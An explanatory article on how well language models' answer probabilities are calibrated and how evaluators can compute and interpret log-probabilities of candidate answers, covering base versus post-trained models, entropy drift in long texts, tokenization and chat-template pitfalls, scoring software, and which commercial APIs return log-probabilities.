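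The conjecture covers only the top answer. For the whole distribution over classes to be calibrated, the model's loss would have to be one that no reweighting in a much larger family could reduce. In this family, each class has its own factor, which can depend on all the class probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the family too large to learn and do not expect full calibration in general. So the theory does not guarantee calibration for an answer the model ranks third, which may well be the one an evaluator has put in the prompt.

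### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems in words
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
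- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard

They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and put five examples with answers before each question. The examples set the style of the response: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or (for mathematics only) chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. They varied the structure of the sentence examples to encourage the models to phrase the same answer in different ways.

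For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1. In most of the mathematics tests, a simple program extracted the final answer. In the other tests, a post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each response to a short answer, and on the factual questions it also judged which answers agreed. They measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. For example, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.017 with short answers to the OpenMathInstruct questions and 0.031 with full sentences. This small difference supports the theory that calibration depends on whether the model can predict its answer, not on how it words the answer.

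Model size made little difference either. Models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy across the base models. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the effect of size may depend on the kind of calibration measured. A weak model can be well calibrated because, when it doesn't know an answer, its 50 samples can scatter over many different ones, which makes its confidence low.

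*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small bias in measuring confidence by sampling. The most common answer in a sample is partly the most common by luck, so its share tends to overstate the model's confidence. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up about 56 per cent of 50 samples on average, rather than 50. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the top answer with one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one when the top answer in the first half isn't the model's most probable answer. The downward bias is smaller than the upward one only when the top two answers are nearly tied. In their tests the two methods differed by at most 0.02 in calibration error, so the bias can't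 account for large gaps.

### Post-trained models

The theory does not predict that models trained with objectives other than cross-entropy will be calibrated, and many of the post-trained models in these experiments were miscalibrated, mostly toward overconfidence. When answering the OpenMathInstruct questions in full sentences, the post-trained Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.507, compared with 0.031 for the base version.

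Comparing versions of the same model gives a better idea of the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to raise the probability of responses that people or other models preferred, relative to those they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because the cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning is a proper scoring rule and the DPO objective is not. However, results from one base model can't show that every preference method has the same effect, or that supervised fine-tuning is always harmless.

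Wang and colleagues measured the same kind of confidence in five commercial models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large. On three sets of difficult questions, including SimpleQA, the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 on SimpleQA but an accuracy of 0.482, which means its samples mostly agreed even when they were wrong.

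These errors are large partly because the questions are hard. A model that always gives the same answer to a question has a confidence of 1, so its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the five models got between 5 and 21 per cent of the answers right, such a model would have an error of at least 0.79. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, among overconfident models, accuracy limited calibration error to a maximum of 1 minus accuracy but otherwise had little relation to it. Wang and colleagues had no base versions to compare, so their results show that current commercial models can be badly miscalibrated on hard questions, but not which stage of training is responsible.

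### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Chain-of-thought reasoning also made even base models poorly calibrated. On the OpenMathInstruct questions, the calibration error of the Qwen3-8B base model rose from 0.017 when it gave short answers immediately to 0.203 when it reasoned first. The error of the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 0.030 to 0.202. The mathematical subject matter does not explain the increase, because the same models were calibrated on the same questions when they answered immediately.

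The base models that reasoned were underconfident because of how Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence and accuracy. Confidence is the share of the 50 samples that give the most common answer, and accuracy is whether that answer is correct. Suppose 30 samples give 42 and the other 20 are spread over a dozen different numbers. The confidence is 0.6, but 42 may be almost certain to be right, since correct lines of reasoning all arrive at the same number while mistakes lead to many different ones. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always correct, but its share of the samples was well below 100 per cent.

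Raising the probability of that answer would lower the loss. But the model would have to favour, from its first words, the lines of reasoning that lead to 42, and it cannot predict that 42 will be its most common answer until it has worked through the problem. Chain-of-thought is useful because it lets the model reach answers it couldn't have given immediately, but not knowing the answer at the start also prevents this correction.

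Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, so underconfidence is not a general feature of reasoning.

### Predicting calibration without correct answers

The conjecture is that calibration depends on how easily a model can learn to predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question, reduced each to its final answer, and trained the added matrices to produce those answers directly from the question. For a model that used chain-of-thought, the adapted version had to skip the reasoning and give the answer that the reasoning would have reached.

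They then measured the divergence between the original model's distribution of answers and the adapted model's prediction of it:

gap = loss of the adapted model on the sampled answers − entropy of the original model's answers

A gap of zero would mean that the adapted model predicts the original model's answers as well as possible. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so the adapted model gets full credit for predicting a wrong answer that the original model would have given.

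The experiment covered five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in each of the three response styles. As the conjecture predicts, the combinations of model and style with small gaps had small calibration errors. Both the gaps and the errors were large with chain-of-thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

That last case matters because without it, the result might show only that chain-of-thought differs from immediate answers in two ways. Still, these are only 15 combinations from one model family on one set of questions. The gap also measures only the size of the problem, so an evaluator who found a large gap would know to distrust the model's confidence but not whether to adjust it up or down.

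### Entropy over long texts

An essay or a story has no correct answer class, so for long texts researchers test whether a model is entropy-calibrated. A model passes if the entropy of the text it generates, which is its average loss on its own output, equals its loss on human-written text. The output tends to become incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that language models of the time failed this test. They measured perplexity. This is the exponential of the loss or entropy per token, roughly the number of equally plausible choices for the next token. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the equivalent figure for its own generated text was 61.2. The figure also drifted upwards for three other models.

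Their theory shows how a small error per token allows this. A model could write perfectly except for a 1 in 200 chance, at each of 200 tokens, of switching to random words for the rest of the text. This flaw would raise its loss on human text by only about 0.005 nats per token, but 63 per cent of the texts it generated would end in random words.

Braverman and colleagues also proved that raising the probability of every complete text to the power 1 + α and rescaling corrects the mismatch, if α is chosen to minimize the loss on human text. The corrected model's entropy then equals its loss. The correction cannot raise the loss, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. A practical approximation, which adjusts each token according to the entropy one step ahead, lowered the perplexity of one older model's generated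 text by almost 20 points.

Cao and colleagues, who found that larger models barely reduce the drift on prose, explain this with a simple theory in which a model goes off course once it generates a token it saw only once in training. In many kinds of text, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ (this α is unrelated to the one above). After m training tokens, the chance of generating a once-seen token is proportional to

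m^(1/α − 1)

If α is close to 1, as it usually is for prose, the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because new text keeps introducing new rare words. For α = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth.

Cao and colleagues compared these predictions with how the mismatch between entropy and loss changed with model size in four families of base models:

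| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Short stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The predictions are roughly right, and programs improve faster than prose in both groups. Three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The newer families may also have improved for other reasons, such as a change in their training data.

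In practice, developers control the drift by lowering the temperature, excluding unlikely tokens, or instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy fell too far and ended up below the loss. These models can write long, coherent texts, but they give too little probability to much of what people write.

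Cao and colleagues prove that this cost is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each token according to the entropy H of everything that would follow it:

new probability of a token ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α) × exp(−α·H)

The procedure fits a separate α for each position, working backwards from the end of the text. If a predictor can estimate H with an average error of δ, the remaining mismatch between entropy and loss is at most about 2δ per token, plus a small term for imperfect fitting, and the loss is no higher than before. Like reweighting answers, correcting the next token depends on predicting something about the rest of the text. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every entry in the vocabulary.

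*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a workable version that looks only four tokens ahead and calculates the entropy for just a few candidate tokens. The entropy of the generated text stayed close to the target, while common methods that exclude unlikely tokens consistently missed it. On a sample of GSM8K problems, accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for always choosing the most likely token. The guarantee covers only the entropy of the next few tokens, so entropy could still drift over longer stretches.

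## Computing the log-probability of an answer in the prompt

Nakkiran and colleagues estimated answer probabilities by sampling 50 responses to each question. An evaluator with a specific answer in mind can get its probability more directly by appending it to the question and scoring the combined text. Details of tokenization and software can change the result, sometimes by a large factor.

### The procedure

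Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a base model divides its probability among three possible capitals of Australia.

1. Write a prompt that leads up to an answer, such as "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:", and append the first candidate, " Canberra".
2. Convert the joined text to tokens and note which of them belong to the answer.
3. Run the model once over the whole text.
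4. Take the log-probability of each answer token from the distribution at the position before it. For the first answer token, that is the position of the last token of the prompt.
5. Add up these log-probabilities.
6. Repeat with the other candidates, leaving the prompt unchanged.
7. Exponentiate each sum to get a probability. To compare only the candidates with each other, also divide each probability by their total.

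Here are some invented numbers, with "Canberra" split into " Can" and "berra":

| Answer | Token log-probabilities | Sum | Probability | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −0.9, −0.01 | −0.91 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Sydney | −1.2 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | −3.0 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Almost all the uncertainty about "Canberra" is in its first token, because "berra" is nearly certain after " Can".

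A long answer can have a very low log-probability, and exponentiating a value such as −800 in standard double-precision arithmetic gives exactly zero. Subtracting the largest sum from all the sums before exponentiating avoids this without changing the normalised values.

### The missing probability

The three raw probabilities add up to 0.75. The other 0.25 covers everything else the model might have written after "Answer:", including other cities, "The capital is Canberra", "It's Sydney" and "I don't know".

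Normalising ignores this 0.25. The 0.53 is the probability of "Canberra" given that the answer starts with one of the three names, so it depends on which names the evaluator listed. Without Sydney on the list, it would be 0.89. The normalised values would also be the same if all three raw probabilities were a thousand times smaller, even though the model would then almost never give any of the three answers in that form. An evaluator should therefore report the total raw probability of the listed answers alongside the normalised values.

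The total also shows whether other wordings could change the ranking. If all of the missing 0.25 went to other ways of saying Sydney, Sydney would have 0.55 and Canberra only 0.40. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple test. Other wordings cannot change the top answer if

1 − total probability of the candidates < probability of the top candidate − probability of the second

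In the Canberra example, the missing probability is 0.25 and the top answer leads by only 0.10, so the missing probability could change the ranking. If the two candidates had 0.55 and 0.35 instead, the missing 0.10 would be less than the lead of 0.20, and the top answer would stay first however the missing probability was divided.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this total for six models released between 2020 and 2022. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the total was almost zero when the prompt contained neither the question nor the answer choices. Listing the choices raised it to 67 per cent on average, even without the question. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points, though it improved accuracy more. When the prompt listed the choices and included two worked examples, probability on other wordings of the choices could have changed the instruction-tuned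 models' answers in at most 5 per cent of cases.

A high total does not mean the model answers well. Two of the three base models, including the 30-billion-parameter OPT, were most accurate when the total was lowest. Listing the choices also changes the question the model is answering and makes its answer depend on the letters and order of the options.

### Several wordings of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that rewording an answer can change how it ranks against other answers. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. The model would rarely write "U.S. of A." in response to any question, and more common names for the country get most of the probability. Holtzman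 and colleagues call this surface form competition.

Their correction compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same kind of text:

score = ln P(answer | question) − ln P(answer | neutral phrase)

This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely one thing makes another. Suppose that after the bare word "Answer:" the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.001, Sydney 0.003 and Melbourne 0.002. Adding the question then multiplies these probabilities by about 400, 100 and 25. Canberra's multiplier is 4 times Sydney's, although its probability with the question is only 1.3 times Sydney's, because Sydney was more likely without the question.

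On most of 16 multiple-choice test sets, this score chose the right answer at least as often as any other method Holtzman and colleagues tried, for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. To test whether competition between wordings was the reason, they reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. In the original form, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed form, it scores the same continuation, that the bar closed, after each cause, so different wordings cannot compete.

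One example worked as predicted. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a factor of 55 for nearly the same answer. The reversed sentence had a log-probability of about −12 with either time. The overall accuracy figures are less convincing. Raw probabilities did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for only four of the eight models. For the largest model, reversing the questions lowered accuracy from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent, while the PMI score reached 89.2 per cent on the originals. The reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide some of the benefit of reversing, but competition between wordings may explain only part of the improvement from PMI.

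Later results also show limits to the method's usefulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the method always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the choices. When the prompt did list them, it generally reduced accuracy for the two strongest models, which did best with that kind of prompt. They also point out that the method replaces competition between wordings with competition between questions, because an answer that fits many questions gets a lower score.

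A more basic objection to using PMI to measure belief is that the multipliers of 400, 100 and 25 are not probabilities. Turning them into a distribution would require summing over every possible string, including very unlikely ones whose probabilities are unreliable. By Bayes' rule, ranking answers by PMI is also the same as ranking them by how probable each answer makes the question. This ignores how probable each answer was beforehand, which a rational belief would take into account.

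An evaluator who wants a probability can instead list the common wordings of each answer and add up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of the answer in any wording, since no list is complete. No string on the list may be the beginning of another. The probability of "Canberra" already includes that of "Canberra, Australia", so adding both would count the longer string twice.

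### Dividing by length

Extra tokens can never raise the sum, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Many evaluators therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. For "Canberra" this gives −0.455, which exponentiates to 0.63 instead of 0.40. The single-token answers stay at 0.30 and 0.05.

The 0.63 is the geometric mean of the two token probabilities. Unlike the probabilities of different answers, these scores can add up to more than 1. If a model gave ten different two-token answers a probability of 0.1 each, each would score about 0.32, for a total of about 3.2. The score also depends on the tokenizer. If " Canberra" were a single token and still had a probability of 0.40, its score would be 0.40 instead of 0.63.

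Length normalisation can favour an unlikely answer whose ending is predictable. Suppose the example also included "Wagga Wagga", a city in New South Wales, as four tokens with log-probabilities of −4.0, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.01. Its probability would be 0.018, but its average log-probability would be about −1.01, giving it a score of 0.37. It would rank above Sydney, which is 17 times as probable.

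Even so, the method often selects the right answer more reliably than raw probability. Holtzman and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. At each step, a model may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens, which lowers the probability of long answers most. Length may also be a rough substitute for the neutral-phrase probability in the PMI score. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of similar overall frequency, so an answer with more tokens is usually rarer regardless of the question.

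No scoring rule wins everywhere. Holtzman and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Test | Raw probability | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Within each row, the model and questions are the same, but the choice of score changes accuracy by 9 to 25 points. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that raw probability works better on ARC Easy because many of the right answers are stock phrases. In HellaSwag, many wrong endings are on topic but strange in themselves, so dividing by an ending's own probability removes useful information.

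Researchers still use length-normalised scores to decide what a model "chooses". Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, gave ten open models a questionnaire with 96 everyday situations and six possible replies to each. Each reply expressed a different belief about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. They counted the reply with the highest length-normalised log-probability as the model's choice. After training on reactions that expressed one of the beliefs, the models chose that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on parts of the questionnaire that the training had not covered. A fixed preference for some reply lengths would affect choices before and after training, so it is unlikely to explain the change. It could still determine which reply scores highest in a given situation, so a single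 choice is weaker evidence than the change.

### Where the answer begins and ends

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Sydney" and "Sydney" are different tokens. The prompt should normally end right after "Answer:", with the space at the start of the candidate answer. If the prompt ends with a space, the model has to continue from a separate space token, which rarely comes before an ordinary word in its training text. Characters on either side of the join can also merge into one token. An evaluator can catch this by tokenizing the prompt alone and checking that the joined text starts with the same tokens.

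A related error occurs at the end of the answer, because the space that would mark the end of a word belongs to the next token. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) gives the example "I was a mat", where the next token could well be "ron". The token " mat" may have a high probability only because it starts "matron". If its probability is 0.02 and "ron" follows it 90 per cent of the time, "mat" as a complete word has a probability of at most 0.002. Because of this error, the apparent probabilities of all possible words can fail to add up to 1. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives corrections for different kinds of tokenizer.

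The evaluator can score a complete answer by including the probability that the answer stops. This means appending a full stop, a line break or the end-of-text token, or adding up the probabilities of all three at the position after the answer. This might matter a good deal in the capital example, because a text that starts with "Sydney" could continue "is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra". If the answer stops after "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and after "Sydney" with probability 0.6, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.18, which makes Canberra twice as likely as Sydney instead of 1.3 times as likely. The evaluator should use the same set of endings for every candidate.

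### Several tokenizations of one string

A tokenizer splits " Canberra" in one standard way, but the model also gives some probability to other token sequences that spell the same word, such as " C", "an" and "berra". An eight-letter word has 128 splits if every fragment is in the vocabulary. The exact probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for using this sum and estimates it by sampling splits.

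Computing the exact sum over all splits is usually infeasible. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Its sampling estimates suggest that the standard split has nearly all the probability, although nobody could compute the true sum to check. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result across several models and data sets. Leaving out the other splits changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases, and by more in texts with long, complex words. A change of 0.5 per cent in Canberra's log-probability of −0.91 would move its probability from 0.403 to 0.404. An evaluator can ignore the other splits for ordinary answers, but unusual names and chemical terms need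 more care.

### The chat template

Post-trained models take conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Software often adds these tokens automatically. If an evaluator sends "Question: … Answer: Canberra" as a user's message, the software may add a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. A program that scores the last two tokens of the input will then score these markers instead of "Canberra".

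To measure how likely the assistant is to give an answer, the evaluator should put the question in the user's turn and the candidate answer at the start of the assistant's turn, then score only the candidate answer. If the answer is in the user's turn, its score reflects how likely a user is to write it, which may differ. The marker that closes the assistant's turn can serve as the end-of-answer token.

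Leaving out the template is right for a base model. With a post-trained model, it still gives a valid probability, but for a kind of text the model may rarely have seen during post-training.

### What scoring software returns

*What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, an exchange on the vLLM forum, gives scoring multiple-choice options without generating text as one use of the prompt log-probabilities that vLLM can return. vLLM includes the supplied token's log-probability even when that token ranks low, so the evaluator does not need the whole distribution. vLLM normally caches its computation for a prefix that several prompts share, but it recomputes the full prompt when the user requests these values. Scoring ten candidates after a 5,000-token document therefore means processing more than 50,000 tokens.

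The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes this calculation in Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models. *Perplexity*, a page of Inspect's documentation, describes one scorer that covers all the tokens in a prompt and another that covers only the target tokens at the end. Both need prompt log-probabilities, which Inspect currently supports only through vLLM and through Amazon's SageMaker service when it runs vLLM. UK AISI recommends a connection that sends raw text without a chat template, because role markers would distort the scores.

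Inspect scores only the last token unless the evaluator supplies the number of target tokens or the target text as metadata. For "Canberra", the last token is "berra", which has a probability of 0.99, whereas the whole answer has a probability of 0.40. The scorer also uses perplexity, which is normalized by length, so recovering the answer's log-probability requires multiplying the log of the perplexity by minus the number of tokens. Canberra has two tokens and a perplexity of exp(0.455) = 1.58, so its log-probability is −2 × ln 1.58 = −0.91.

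An evaluator also needs to know whether the software applied the temperature before returning the values. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between " Can" and " Sydney" doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, so " Can" looks 1.8 times as likely instead of 1.3 times. By default, vLLM returns values without the temperature applied. It can also return raw scores (logits), but their sum over an answer has no useful meaning.

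Some interfaces provide log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each step of a generated response. *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, another exchange on the vLLM forum, recommends requesting a list of these tokens and looking up the wanted one. If the token is missing, its probability is no higher than the lowest one on the list. The list is even less helpful for answers of several tokens. For "Canberra", it could show the probability of " Can", which might also start "Canada", but it would show "berra" only if the model had generated " Can".

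### Numerical differences between runs

Log-probabilities can differ between runs of the same program, as well as between programs, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, with four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that parallel calculations on graphics processors have this problem, and that higher precision reduces the differences but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

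The order of the additions can depend on other users' requests, because servers process several requests together and the size of the batch can change how the processor groups its additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as a main reason why commercial models give varying results. It also cites experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

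Small numerical differences affect the scoring of a fixed answer less than they affect generation. During generation, a tiny difference can change one token and therefore everything after it, whereas an answer in the prompt stays the same. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user comparing two programs at 32-bit precision found relative differences below 1 per cent. A 1 per cent difference in Canberra's log-probability would change its probability by less than 0.004. For an answer with a log-probability of −16, the same relative difference would change the log-probability by 0.16 and the probability by about 17 per cent.

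*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) proposes measuring the standard deviation and range of token probabilities over repeated runs. An evaluator could do this whenever a conclusion depends on a small difference in probability, and could also fix the software version, numerical precision and batch size.

### Which commercial models return log-probabilities

The scoring procedure works for any open model, because the evaluator controls the software. Companies that offer models only through their own interfaces decide how much log-probability data to return, and by late 2026 several of the leading ones returned very little.

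OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. This implies that the first three can return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but the guide does not guarantee it.

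Users' tests of earlier models suggest that the availability of log-probabilities varies with the model and the request, so each case needs checking. According to an article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum*, OpenAI provides no log-probabilities for its GPT-5 models, but contributors to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, obtained some from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. In one contributor's tests, GPT-5.2 and 5.4 returned the log-probability of the generated token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another contributor later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list when the response had to follow a fixed data format.

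Google has also moved away from offering log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A reply said that this was intended and that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them. According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities. The article suggests that companies withhold them partly because they make it easier to train a competing model on the outputs.

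When these interfaces return log-probabilities, they return them only for tokens the model generates, so an evaluator cannot simply supply "Canberra" and read off its probability. Some interfaces used to let developers write the start of the model's response, which would have helped with answers of several tokens, but Anthropic ended this with its Claude 4.6 models.

### Sampling as a substitute

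Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If an answer has probability p and the evaluator takes n independent samples, the standard error of its observed share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 samples and a probability of 0.6, the standard error is √(0.24/50) = 0.07, so the observed share will fall between about 0.46 and 0.74 in 95 per cent of experiments. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,400 samples. Rankings are also uncertain. If the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.40 and "Sydney" with probability 0.30, "Sydney" will be more frequent in about one in six sets of 50 samples.

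Small probabilities are much harder to measure by sampling. An answer with a probability of 0.01 will be absent from 50 samples about 60 per cent of the time. When an answer never appears in 50 samples, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 0.06. GPT-3's log-probability of −16 for "it was 3 AM" corresponds to about one sample in nine million, but scoring measures it in a single run.

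Sampling has the advantage of counting every wording of an answer, provided the evaluator sorts the responses correctly. It also measures the model as the provider runs it, including any temperature or filter the provider applies. With GPT-6 Astra, developers cannot change the temperature or the filter that removes unlikely tokens. The share of samples that give an answer then estimates how often that service gives it, and may differ from the probability in the model's raw output even with unlimited samples.

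## How the question's format changes the result

An evaluator can avoid most of the problems caused by different wordings of the same answer by rewriting the question so that a single token gives the answer. The evaluator can list the options under letters and score the letters, or propose an answer and score "True" or "Yes". The score is then the probability of a letter or a word like "True" instead of the probability of the answer's text. These formats also add errors, because models assign higher probability to some letters, words and option positions regardless of the question.

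### What each probability refers to

| Format | Prompt | Scored token | The probability that… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct completion | The question, then "Answer:" | " Canberra" | the text continues with this name |
| Option letters | The question, three lettered cities, then "Answer:" | "B" | the letter beside Canberra comes next, given this list |
| True/False | The question, "Proposed answer: Canberra", then "(A) True (B) False" | "A" | the label for "True" comes next |
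| Yes/No | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | " Yes" | the reply starts with "Yes" |

Direct completion splits an answer's probability among its possible wordings. Labeling the options with letters avoids this, but the letters' probabilities only show how likely each option is relative to the others listed. True/False and Yes/No questions ask about one answer at a time, so the probabilities of rival answers need not add up to 1. For example, when asked whether each city is the capital of Australia, a model might give "True" a probability of 0.8 for Canberra, 0.5 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne.

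In the usual True/False format, the scored token is a letter, as in a multiple-choice question with two options. In a Yes/No question, the scored token is the word itself, so the evaluator should add up the probabilities of "Yes", " yes" and other spellings. Any general preference the model has for one of the two words affects the result directly.

To answer with a letter or number, a model must work out which option is right and match it to its label. Weak models can fail at the matching. In *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues asked five older models which of two sentences, such as "Aalok likes Ben" and "Aalok hates Ben", went better with "Aalok and Ben are friends". When the models had to answer "1" or "2", they were right 49 to 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. MPT-7B chose the first sentence in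 346 of 350 cases. But the same models were right 72 to 83 per cent of the time when the researchers compared the log-probabilities they gave the "friends" sentence after each of the other two. More capable models generally do better with letters.

### Calibration on lettered questions

The best-known evidence that lettered answers can be well calibrated comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested four Anthropic base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on MMLU, TruthfulQA, a logic test, a reading test and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests. Each prompt listed the choices as (A), (B) and so on, and the researchers recorded the model's probability for each label.

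The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. The calibration charts included the probabilities of all the options, so they are also evidence of how well calibrated the models are on answers they rank low. Most calibration tests ignore those answers.

Calibration was worse when the options had no letters and the models had to write out the chosen one in full. It improved when five example questions with answers came before the test question. It also improved with model size in almost all cases. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, calibration error had no noticeable relation to accuracy.

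Kadavath and colleagues took the example questions from the test itself, so the models had seen what its questions and answers looked like. An evaluator with one unusual question has no such examples and should expect calibration closer to the weaker results found without examples.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and left the probability of that option badly calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and including 20 examples in the prompt did not help. If a question lists three presidents, the model only has to compare them, but adding "none of the above" means it must also judge whether any of them is right. Good calibration on ordinary lettered questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when every option is wrong.

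### Judging one proposed answer

Kadavath and colleagues tried to measure this absolute judgement with True/False questions. They use P(True) to mean the probability the model gives to the label for "True". In a first test, they asked separately about the right answer to each BIG-Bench question and about one random wrong answer. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

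The calibration in that test depends on half the proposed answers being right. Suppose the model gives an answer a P(True) of 0.8. The odds that the answer is right started at 1 to 1, so the evidence has multiplied them by 4. If an evaluator instead proposes ten candidates per question and only one is right, the odds start at 1 to 9. The same evidence raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, so a model that still gave 0.8 would be badly overconfident.

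The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, math word problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing word. This is harder, because a model's own mistakes tend to seem plausible to it. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the average answer. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

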